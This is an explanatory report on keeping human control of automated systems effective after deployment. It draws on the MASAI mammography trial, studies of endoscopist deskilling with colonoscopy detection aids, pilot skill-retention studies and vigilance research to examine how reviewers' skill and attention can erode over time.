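# Checking that human control of an automated system still works after deployment

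## How work is divided between people and machines, and what the division assumes

Human control of an automated system means that people can notice when the machine is going wrong and change what happens next. Organisations that give machines consequential work usually promise this control. Airlines keep pilots in the cockpit with the autopilot, hospitals have a doctor review the diagnostic software's results before acting on them, and companies that run AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks largely by themselves) often require a person to approve the riskier steps. Keeping the promise depends on whether those people have the skills, information and time to intervene, and whether anyone supports them when they say stop. Any of these conditions can change after deployment, even if the machine still works as designed.

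Before a system goes into use, someone has to decide which tasks the machine performs, which tasks people perform, and who can overrule whom. This allocation decision produces an architecture, which consists of the tasks, the order of the steps, the information each person sees, and the powers to approve, stop or reverse. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) uses the term "interaction architecture" for nearly the same thing and includes timing and access to information in it. On that view, two hospitals with the same software and the same doctors have different architectures if doctors see the software's answer before looking at the scan in one hospital and afterwards in the other.

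The levels of driving automation are a familiar way to divide work between people and machines. According to Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, the driver does everything at level 0 and shares control with the car at levels 1 and 2. At level 3 the car drives under supervision, and at levels 4 and 5 it has full operational control, with distant human monitoring at most. Calvert also reports three options from the debate on autonomous weapons. People can confine the weapon to a fixed operating area and set of conditions ("boxed" autonomy), keep control of every critical event themselves ("denied"), or watch at all times and step in when necessary ("supervised").

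### In the loop, on the loop, and in control

The common names for these arrangements describe where the person is relative to a loop. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, no one can intervene in time. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, uses the first two terms this way. The third describes much ordinary machinery. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of a fuel injector pump, which works too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers fix its limits beforehand.

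Names such as "human in the loop" are convenient but misleading. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces the image to engineering diagrams of remotely operated robots, where information runs from the sensors to a controller and instructions run back to the motors. A person in that loop steers the robot. In everyday speech, however, keeping a colleague "in the loop" only means sending them information. A compliance officer who receives a copy of every automated decision but can stop none of them is in the loop in the everyday sense but not in the engineering sense. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the phrase reassures people without describing anything, and they ask for evidence of what the person's presence changes.

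Manheim and Homewood make the cut more cleanly. Control, for them, operates before or during the machine's action and aims to prevent a failure; oversight comes afterwards, or sits at the level of management and policy, and works by detection, repair and incentives. Put more simply, someone with control can change the outcome, and someone with only oversight can watch and report. Oversight that is meant to prevent harm needs control behind it, since an alarm protects nobody unless someone can act on it. The line can be hard to draw in practice. A quality inspector who rejects faulty goods at the end of an automated production line oversees the line, if one draws the system's boundary before the inspector's desk, and controls its output if one draws it after. (Many writers, and the EU's AI Act, use "human oversight" for watching and intervening together, so the word needs care wherever it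 turns up in a law or a policy.)

Being in the loop or on the loop does not guarantee control. A clerk who must approve a recommendation every few seconds is in the loop but may control nothing. An operator on the loop of a slow chemical process may control a great deal, given good instruments and a working shutdown.

### What makes control effective

A reviewer here is anyone whose task is to check or supervise the machine's work, whatever their job title. Human control is effective when the reviewers assigned to a system can notice a relevant error in time and change the outcome. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), written by computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers, gives the fullest account of what this requires. It derives four conditions from the purpose of the job, which it takes to be reducing risk.

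The person needs causal power, meaning that something they can do would make a difference. An observer lacks it, and so does someone whose stop button does not work. They also need epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation, though not everything, to see that a risk is near and which action would avert it. They need self-control, which is the ability to choose an action and carry it through. Someone watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles loses it, through no fault of their own, when the shift is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Finally, they need fitting intentions, because a reviewer who does not care about the risk, or wants it to happen, will not reduce it.

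Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are also what makes a person morally responsible for an outcome. A reviewer who loses causal power or knowledge after deployment but stays in the role will probably still be blamed, but will no longer deserve it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, which creates an illusion of control.

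Gaube and colleagues sort what effective control depends on into human factors (knowledge, skill, motivation), technical factors (the machine's reliability, its displays and warnings) and organisational factors (working time, resources, clear responsibilities). They also separate the oversight architecture, a static plan of who is there and with what powers, from the oversight process, in which people repeatedly monitor, judge the risk, decide and intervene. The process exists only while people carry it out, so an auditor can check only the architecture on paper. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant signs are available and the reviewer detects them and interprets them correctly. Intervention succeeds only if the reviewer has the permission, skill, willingness and correct picture of the situation needed to act, and if the intervention is feasible at that moment with acceptable consequences.

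For the purpose of checking a system in use, these lists reduce to five factors:

- Skill: the reviewer can do the task, or judge the machine's result, well enough to recognise an error and put it right.
- Attention and independent judgement: the reviewer is actually looking, and reaches a view that does not simply repeat the machine's.
- Time: enough of it lies between the first sign of an error and the point at which nobody can undo the result.
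- Information: the reviewer can see the evidence that would expose the error, and knows what state the machine is in.
- Authority: the reviewer has permission to stop or reverse the machine, a means that works, and an employer who does not punish its use.

The five do not correspond one to one with the four conditions. Sterz and colleagues, for instance, list time pressure as a threat to both causal power and epistemic access, and training as a support for all four conditions. The five are useful because each can weaken on its own, and someone can check whether it has. The list covers slackened intentions under attention, and intentions distorted by conflicting duties under authority. It leaves out outright malice, which an organisation has to deal with through hiring and security.

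Human control can fail if any one of the five factors is seriously lacking, even when the other four are strong. Strength in one factor can make up for a small weakness in another. For example, an inexpert reviewer with an hour may do as well as an expert with five minutes. But skill cannot make up for being unable to see the screen.

### A worked example: reading mammograms in Sweden

European breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, because the second finds some cancers the first misses. This takes many hours, and radiologists are in short supply. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tried a different way of dividing this work within the Swedish national programme.

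*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that divided the reading of scans between software and radiologists. In the AI group, commercial software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read scans scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious spots on scans scoring 8 or more. Readers saw the score from the start but switched on the marks only after a first look without them. A radiologist always decided whether to recall the woman for further tests, though radiologists were instructed to recall women whose scans scored in roughly the top 1% unless the alarm was obviously false. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

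The researchers showed the score first so that it would influence the radiologists, making them slower to raise doubtful findings on low-risk scans and more suspicious of high-risk ones. That is a sensible use of a good score. But when the software wrongly gives a cancer a low score, the only safeguard is a single radiologist who has just seen a score suggesting that there is probably no cancer.

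In the planned safety analysis of about 80,000 women, radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the other group, or 44.3% fewer with AI. They found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the other, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, then reported on all 105,934 women who entered the trial. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, or 29% more per woman screened, with 44.2% fewer readings.

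Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (2026), checked whether screening with AI missed more cancers than screening without it. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to tolerate an increase of at most 20%, so the AI arrangement passed, but the confidence interval is too wide to show that it reduced interval cancers. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

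A hospital could reasonably adopt the arrangement on this evidence, but making it permanent would require assumptions about radiologists that the trial could not test.

| Factor | What a permanent version assumes | What the trial can say |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Radiologists who read with AI for years still read well without it, and newcomers can learn the work under the new arrangement | Nothing: the readers kept practising without AI, and 14 of the 16 had more than five years' experience |
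| Attention and independent judgement | Readers go on searching low-score scans with care and go on rejecting false alarms | No harm visible over about 20 months; nothing about years of routine use |
| Time | Managers leave each reader enough minutes per scan once the second reader has gone | Nothing: the researchers counted readings and did not time them |
| Information | A given score goes on meaning the same level of risk | Held for one software version and one maker's mammography machines |
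| Authority | Readers remain free to dismiss a high score | Readers used this freedom often; nothing about later commercial or legal pressure |

The gap on skill follows from the trial's design. Before each reading session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide whether to read with or without AI. This shared the work fairly and gave them constant practice at unaided reading. Since the comparison group needed two readers for every scan, nearly two thirds of all readings in the trial were done without AI. A hospital that adopts the AI arrangement for everyone ends that practice. A radiologist who used to read 5,000 scans a year might then read about 2,800, all with an AI score attached. Or the hospital might keep each radiologist's workload the same and employ fewer radiologists, in which case fewer people could return to double reading if the software failed. In the trial, the software failed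 to produce a score for 368 scans, 0.7% of the AI group, and those went to ordinary double reading.

Lång and colleagues took the unchanged false-positive rate as a sign that the scores had not caused harmful automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong advice or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. But false positives reveal only the first kind of error. The second kind leads to missed cancers, for which the interval-cancer figures are better evidence, and those figures are somewhat reassuring. Lång and colleagues also warned that over-reliance could grow with time. The scans with scores of 1 to 7, about three quarters of the total, illustrate this risk, because radiologists found only six cancers in 30,464 of them. At the 50 scans an hour that the researchers assumed as a typical pace, a reader working through only these scans would go about 100 hours, on average,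 between cancers.

The trial is most encouraging on the question of authority. The software classed 7.2% of scans as high risk, but radiologists recalled only 2.1% of the women in the AI group. Even among women with the very highest scores, where the instructions favoured recall, they recalled just 38.9%. The radiologists were clearly not simply approving the software's flags, and their decisions mattered to the results, because many more healthy women would have been called back for tests if they had followed every flag.

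### Why approval goes out of date

A trial or a regulator's approval is evidence about one version of a machine, one mix of cases, one group of people and one organisation at a particular point, and all four change over time.

Vendors update their software, and Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers could run later versions on them. That is a good check on the software, but it cannot show how radiologists behave once they work with the new version. The cases change too, partly because of the architecture. A more sensitive method finds a backlog of cancers in its first round, as Lång and colleagues point out. Later rounds may contain fewer, so readers may need to revise their sense of what a score of 10 usually means. The readers also seem to have changed during the trial. The gain in detection was 20% in the first analysis and 29% in the second, and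 Hernström and colleagues suggest that readers were learning to work with the AI and perhaps coming to trust it more. That change helped in the trial, but the same growth in trust, continued for years, could make a reader stop looking. The organisation also changes when it uses the hours it has saved.

Heydari puts the dependence into a short formula:

$$X_{t+1} = F(X_t, I_t, \varepsilon_{t+1})$$

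In the formula, $X_t$ is the state of things at time $t$, including people's skills and their reliance on the machine, $I_t$ is the architecture in force, and $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is chance. Tomorrow's skills therefore depend partly on today's skills and today's architecture. The formula does not determine whether skills rise or fall, and Heydari allows for both, since people who delegate a task may lose practice at doing it while they get better at supervising it. An organisation can change $I_t$ by issuing a memo, but reassigning a task to a person does not restore the skill to perform it.

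The same paper points out that a machine's apparent benefit can grow while performance gets worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that assisted performance falls from 90 to 85 over some years while people's unaided performance (how well they do the task without the machine) falls from 80 to 70. The apparent benefit grows from 10 points to 15, and an organisation that tracks only that benefit would see progress. MASAI avoided this problem by comparing two ways of working side by side. However, its sensitivity figures describe radiologists and software together, and a joint figure can hold steady while the radiologists' contribution shrinks. Heydari therefore treats the long-term effect on radiologists' abilities as a separate question.

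Screening programmes already monitor their outcomes, but they would notice a decline late. The last woman joined the MASAI trial in December 2022, and the interval-cancer results appeared in January 2026. Langer and colleagues take the more practical view that people can achieve effective oversight only by repeatedly evaluating it and adjusting the design. Nuclear regulation already includes monitoring of human performance after approval.

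*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gave the first clear statement of the underlying problem. It concerned chemical plants and other industrial processes in which designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the computer and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that this arrangement erodes the skill and knowledge the operator needs to take over. Manual skill decays without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people recall readily what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Yet operators have to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than normal running.

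A standby operator also takes over without a feel for what the process is doing. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but an operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. Having operators watch the process constantly doesn't solve this. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working.

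Engineers had been dividing work by listing what people do best and what machines do best, then giving each task to the better performer. Bainbridge concluded that such a list compares abilities at the time it is written but leaves out how people will keep the abilities the plan assigns to them. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may therefore need the greatest investment in training people, which is perhaps the most uncomfortable of the ironies Bainbridge described.

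Bainbridge's argument applies more strongly to some systems than to others. It came from reasoning and a handful of control-room studies, with little measurement of how fast skill fades, and it concerned operators who had stopped doing the task. The radiologists in MASAI still read every scan, although the kind and amount of their practice changed. Any loss of skill would therefore probably be slower, and might mainly affect their ability to find a cancer without a score to guide them. But Bainbridge also noted a concern that former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of the day and "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. Most of the 16 radiologists in Malmö had at least five years' experience in breast imaging and had presumably learned to read mammograms without this software, but their successors may not learn that way.

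## Loss of unaided skill

Bainbridge's warning that skill decays without use leaves open how far it falls and how fast. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, treat the matter as bookkeeping. A person's future ability to catch errors equals whatever survives of the present ability plus whatever new practice and training have added. Write $K_t$ for skill in month $t$, $\delta$ for the share that fades in a month, and $p$ for the amount that a month's practice puts back:

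$$K_{t+1} = (1-\delta)K_t + p$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person loses 10% of their skill each month and practice adds 10 units. Skill then stays at 100, because the gain matches the loss. If automation halves the practice, skill falls slowly towards 50, reaching 95 after one month and about 77 after six. A three-month trial might easily miss this decline. A beginner who starts from zero with the reduced practice improves towards 50 but never exceeds it.

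Skills fade at different rates. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls if they had learned to do so well, but they had become much worse at recalling the steps of a procedure, picturing where the aircraft was, doing mental arithmetic and recognising that something was abnormal. Checking a machine depends mostly on the kinds of skill that faded more.

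### Why reviewing gives different practice from doing

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer. Without a detection aid, the doctor has to search the whole video and then judge whatever looks odd. The aid draws a box on the screen around anything that resembles a polyp. The doctor still decides what is in the box, so they get plenty of practice at judging possible polyps but may get less at finding them.

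There is some direct evidence that doctors search differently when the aid is on. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a significantly shorter distance across colonoscopy videos with the aid. This could mean that they searched more efficiently. The gastroenterologists Levartovsky and Kopylov, whose letter appeared in the same correspondence as one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), instead think the doctors were looking for the aid's boxes rather than for polyps. They add that doctors in the same experiment mistook normal tissue for a polyp more often when they had the aid.

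In their letter, Van de Sande and colleagues object to calling all of this a loss. Doctors who can rely on the boxes may give more attention to exposing hidden folds of the bowel or deciding which growths matter, which they call skill reallocation. In their view, it becomes unsafe only when an institution fails to preserve the skills people need when the aid is absent or wrong. That seems right in principle, but it means someone has to check whether doctors still have those skills.

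### Why assisted results hide the loss

Results from daily work with the machine on have the same weakness as the Swedish trial's sensitivity figures: they describe people and software together. Suppose the software catches a share $m$ of all errors and the person independently catches a share $h$. Together they catch

$$1-(1-m)(1-h)$$

With $m$ at 90% and $h$ at 80%, the pair catches 98% of errors. If the person's share then falls to 60%, the pair still catches 96%, a difference that could pass for an ordinary bad quarter. And if a software update has meanwhile raised $m$ to 95%, the pair is back at exactly 98%, with the person a quarter less able than before. (People and software tend to miss the same difficult cases, so the true joint figures would be lower, but the masking works in the same way.)

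Asking people how skilled they still are does little to reveal skill loss. Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* summarises a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but they flew all five manoeuvres below the standard for a US airline transport licence.

The only way to see unaided performance is to measure it with the aid off. Three groups of researchers have done this for colonoscopy.

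### Poland: a fall within three months

Colonoscopy suits this kind of study because doctors' performance can be measured well by the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates later develop fewer cancers.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied records from four Polish centres that began using a detection aid in late 2021. The centres were part of a randomised trial in which the aid was automatically switched on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors did both aided and unaided procedures. The researchers compared unaided procedures from roughly the three months before the aid was introduced with those from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre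 to allow time for everyone to get used to the aid. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

Before the aid arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without the aid, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex, with an odds ratio of 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89).

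On days with the aid, the rate was 25.3%. A centre that compared only aided and unaided days after installation would have concluded that the aid raised the rate by about three percentage points, although its doctors had achieved a higher rate than either before they had the aid. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier randomised trials overstated the aid's benefit in a similar way, if the doctors in the unaided groups had already grown used to it. Zhou replies that one cannot tell without knowing whether the doctors in each trial had.

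The Polish result calls for caution, partly because the decline was very uneven. Detection fell from 39.7% to 27.6% at the centre with the highest starting rate, but only from 21.7% to 20.9% at the centre with the lowest. It fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen men, and the men's decline is small enough to be chance. Anyone who starts unusually high is likely to score somewhat lower on the next measurement, with or without a machine, and the researchers acknowledge that this regression to the mean could explain part of the large drops.

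The clinics also got busier. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to perform diagnostic procedures on people from the waiting list. The number of these procedures, aided and unaided combined, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Doctors in a hurry may withdraw the camera faster and see less. The records contained no withdrawal times, which Zhou considers an important omission, so nobody can rule out this effect.

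It is also unclear what declined. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the doctors had not simply changed with time, because the skills of such experienced people are unlikely to shift much over a few months. But that argument also counts against a loss of skill in so short a time. It fits better with a loss of effort or concentration on the days without the aid. The researchers lean towards this explanation themselves, as they suppose that doctors who rely on the aid become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. A missed adenoma is equally bad for the patient in either case, but the remedy differs, since a doctor who has stopped concentrating may not need retraining.

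The extra growths missed may also have been less dangerous ones. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are closer to cancer, was 0.062 per procedure before and 0.063 after.

### Japan and Norway: no fall

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre in Japan from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre fitted the aid in half of its examination rooms and spread patients equally between the rooms. The researchers selected two matched groups of 2,356 from 5,717 eligible patients, one examined with the aid and one without. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53; none was a novice. After each procedure, the researchers updated a running total of how far results were above or below an expected rate, so that a lasting change in performance would change the slope of the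 plotted total.

Adenoma detection did not decline in the unaided procedures. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the aid was introduced kept improving without it, and doctors below 25% changed little. The improvement in the stronger group is notable because regression to the mean should have lowered their detection rates, as it may have done in Poland.

Three years is long enough for doctors to get better for other reasons, however, and without a group that never used the aid, ordinary learning could have covered up a loss. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with the study, calls it the first robust evidence against skill loss, which is too strong for one centre with no random assignment and, as the editorial itself notes, developers of the aid on the research team. (The editorial also describes the Polish decline as worst among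 less experienced doctors. There were no inexperienced doctors in the Polish study.)

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian test that was planned in advance. Mori was also the senior researcher on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors at three clinics worked first without the aid, then with it, and then without it again. Seven were relatively inexperienced, with between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies each, and six had done more than 1,000. They performed 5,013 procedures between November 2021 and June 2025. The outcome was the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Norway's national registry uses this measure because it needs no laboratory result.

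The experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of procedures before they had the aid, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after they stopped using it. None of these differences was statistically significant. The inexperienced doctors' rate rose clearly with the aid, from 31.9% to 39.5%, and was 36.3% after they stopped using it.

That last figure mostly reflects which doctors did the procedures, rather than a lasting improvement. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors, all with below-average detection rates, did only 17, 25 and 14 procedures in the final phase. When the analysis allowed for differences between doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34), so there was no detectable change.

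### How the three studies fit together

| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all veterans | 53, no novices | 7 inexperienced, 6 experienced |
| Time with the aid | Up to 3 months | Up to 3 years | Several months; for most, about 100 procedures or more |
| Aid in use elsewhere during the unaided test | Yes, on other days | Yes, in other rooms | No |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma or cancer | An adenoma | A polyp of 5 mm or more, by the doctor's estimate |
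| Other explanations for the result | Busier clinics, different patients, unusually high starting rates | Three years of ordinary learning | Ordinary learning, different patients, few procedures by some doctors |
| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Did not fall | No significant change |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian findings can both be true. The Polish doctors did their unaided procedures in between aided ones, while the Norwegian doctors did theirs after the aid had been permanently removed, so the effect may wear off once doctors are back to working alone. The Norwegian study could not show this because its last phase averages over a hundred or more procedures for most doctors, which would hide a dip in the first two weeks. A hospital needs to know about those two weeks in case its software goes down.

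The choice of measure could also explain some of the difference. The rate of advanced adenomas held steady, so the ones the Polish doctors missed may have been mostly small. If so, the Norwegian count, which starts at 5 mm, would have left out many like them.

Statistical power also matters, because a study can find "no significant change" even when skill has fallen. For the experienced Norwegians, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. At a starting rate of 28.3%, that is consistent with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. A drop as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely, but there could have been a smaller drop that would still matter to patients. For the inexperienced doctors, the range is from a fall of about five points to a rise of about seven. In the final phase, these doctors also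 saw older patients and fewer with inflammatory bowel disease (15.1%, down from 25.8%). Both changes make finding polyps more likely and could have hidden a small loss of skill.

The fixed order of phases has a similar effect. The inexperienced doctors' first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, and people at that stage are usually still learning. If the aid had weakened their unaided skill, their general progress might have offset the loss. The experienced doctors pose a different problem, because their results did not improve even while the aid was on. Pedersen and colleagues think some of them may have disliked the aid and used it half-heartedly, and people who largely ignore a machine are unlikely to lose a skill because of it.

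Together, the studies suggest that experienced doctors' unaided detection can fall soon after they begin to use an aid, but does not always. Where it fell, the researchers could not tell whether the cause was lost skill, less effort or a busier clinic, and they did not follow the doctors long enough to see whether detection recovered. In the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) classes the Polish finding as a signal, a category for results that rest on a single study or on a design open to other explanations. In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers also call their work hypothesis-generating and ask for proper trials.

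The Polish results do not support the argument about reallocation. If doctors there had moved their effort to something more useful, one might expect them to find adenomas in more patients with the aid than they did before it was introduced. They found adenomas in fewer patients (25.3% with the aid, against 28.4% before), though the difference could be due to chance. However, a detection rate would not capture every benefit that van de Sande and colleagues have in mind, such as better decisions about which growths to remove.

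### What pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots are a better guide than endoscopists to the long-term effects of automated aids on unaided skill, because pilots have had such aids for most of their careers and endoscopists have had them for a few years.

Casner and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and took the automation away piece by piece. The pilots had flown 17,844 hours on average, nearly three quarters of it in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and steers the aircraft along it. Only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (The flight director is a display that shows the pilot which control movements to make.)

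The pilots could still fly by hand. On arrival, without either system, they held 47 of 48 assigned courses. They strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed 7 times in 48, compared with 4 in 48 with the autopilot on, which the researchers call rustiness.

Navigation went much worse, and only one of the 16 pilots completed the exercise without an error. Without the flight management computer and its map, they had to follow radio beacons and a paper chart, which they had all learned to do in training but had not practised since. Fifteen could still tune the equipment, but the pilots had trouble keeping track of the flight. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who cannot land must break off the approach, six then flew the wrong heading, and three went below the minimum permitted height.

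The researchers also switched off the system that warns of faulty instruments and then made some instruments fail. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong with the altimeter, but five did not look at the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading went wrong at once, 15 of the 16 flew on until the stall warning sounded. The pilots had to notice an oddity, compare it with other evidence and work out what was happening, which is roughly what a reviewer does.

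At intervals, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings when the airspeed indication failed (0.76). Casner and colleagues infer that pilots keep their skills if they actively follow what the computer is doing and lose them if they don't. But the study had only 16 pilots and did not experiment on attention, so it is also possible that pilots who are weaker at navigation find it harder to follow along. The researchers also had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they inferred the loss of skill from the fact that the pilots had once qualified.

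Seven of the pilots reported at least some practice with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training, but they handled the failures no better than the others. The researchers suspect that such training repeats a few familiar failures and does not prepare people for unfamiliar ones. If so, an organisation can log many hours of practice and still not maintain the skill it needs.

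Some pilots retain their hand-flying skill better than others. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand on basic instruments. They compared captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately. Fleet mattered more than any other factor they examined, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours, hours on that type of aircraft or time since flight school.

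This result is slightly at odds with the finding that hand-flying skill survives, probably partly because the studies used different measures. Casner and colleagues counted errors large enough to matter in operation, while Haslbeck and Hoermann averaged every deviation from the ideal path, which detects a decline in skill long before it becomes dangerous. Airlines do not assign pilots to fleets at random, so other differences between the groups may also contribute. But organisations that rely on veterans still have reason for concern, because a long career is weak evidence that someone can do the job unaided if they have hardly done it lately. This is presumably why aviation and nuclear regulators set minimum amounts of recent practice.

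### Skill that never forms

The pilots and most of the doctors in these studies had learned their work before the machine took over part of it. Newcomers may never develop the skill.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported the opposite. This retrospective study compared six young doctors in Poland, three of whom had trained with a detection aid and three without. Each had completed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. In the first 1,000 procedures each doctor did alone and unaided, those who had trained with the aid found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. For sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to miss, the figures were 12.5% and 7.1%. The researchers think the doctors may have learned to inspect thoroughly because of frequent alerts during training. The Polish veterans whose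 unaided detection fell had used the same Olympus product.

This result is less certain than the statistics make it look. The confidence interval for the difference in adenoma detection, 2.9 to 7.6 points, is based on 6,000 patients, but only six people went through the training. Detection rates vary widely among trainees (the researchers cite a range of 14% to 36%), so two groups of three could easily differ by five points regardless of what their teachers did. The study does show that a doctor can learn with an aid and still be able to work without one.

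The inexperienced Norwegians fall in between. The aid raised their detection rate by more than seven points while they had it, and the rate returned to the level their own records predicted once it was gone. They had not become measurably worse, but they do not seem to have learned anything lasting from several months of having polyps pointed out to them. A supervisor who judged them by their aided results would have overestimated their unaided skill.

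Outside medicine, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran an experiment on people learning to use a new programming library. In Gan and Gan's summary, AI assistance can affect how much people learn, and the effect varies with how they use it. Gan and Gan add that this is evidence about how people form a skill and doesn't estimate how fast they lose one they already have. Zhou mentions an experiment in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed less brain activity than people who wrote without AI, but measuring brain activity during a task doesn't test what someone can do afterwards.

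In their letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry most about trainees, who might never develop the way of scanning the bowel that distinguishes the best endoscopists. They want regular sessions with the aid switched off, formal tests of competence, and special teaching on the lesions that aids handle badly. They concede that the guidelines now in preparation for training with AI rest on little evidence.

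A hospital needs different checks for doctors who have lost a skill and doctors who never developed it. It can compare an experienced doctor's current results with those from before the aid was introduced, as the researchers in Poland and Norway did. A doctor who has always had the aid has no earlier record, so the hospital needs to use either a fixed standard or a comparison group of colleagues who trained without it, and that group gets smaller every year. The reassuring results of the pilot studies may also depend on earlier training. Casner and colleagues caution that hand flying survived in people who had once mastered it thoroughly, and that their findings may no longer hold if airlines cut back the basic training.

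## Loss of attention and independent judgement

A reviewer whose skills are intact can still miss an error in plain view. Psychologists have studied four processes that lead to this. Attention declines during long periods of monitoring. After a run of correct outputs, people become complacent, which means they check the machine less than its error rate warrants. Automation bias makes a person more likely to follow the machine's advice in a single decision. People also find a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. All four can affect the same person on the same day, but they have different causes and respond to different remedies.

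| Process | What starts it | How fast it acts | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling attention | Watching for occasional signals over a long period | Within about half an hour | A break, an interruption or feedback on results |
| Complacency | A steadily reliable machine, when the person has other work to do | About 20 minutes in the laboratory | A visible failure, though perhaps only while it lasts |
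| Automation bias | Advice that arrives before the person has reached a view | At once, in the decision at hand | Nothing has to wear off, but the next piece of advice can have the same effect |
| Missing rare errors | A low share of errors among the cases | Within one session | More frequent errors of the same kind, real or planted |

### Long watches

Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies of watchkeeping in 1948, and *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research that followed. In the Mackworth Clock test, people watch a pointer move around a clock-like dial and report the occasional double step. Mackworth's volunteers reliably missed more signals after the first half hour, and Bainbridge's half-hour limit on visual attention comes from this line of work. A telephone call, a half-hour break or information about their results reduced or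 removed the decline, but urging them to pay attention made no difference. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes also helped markedly.

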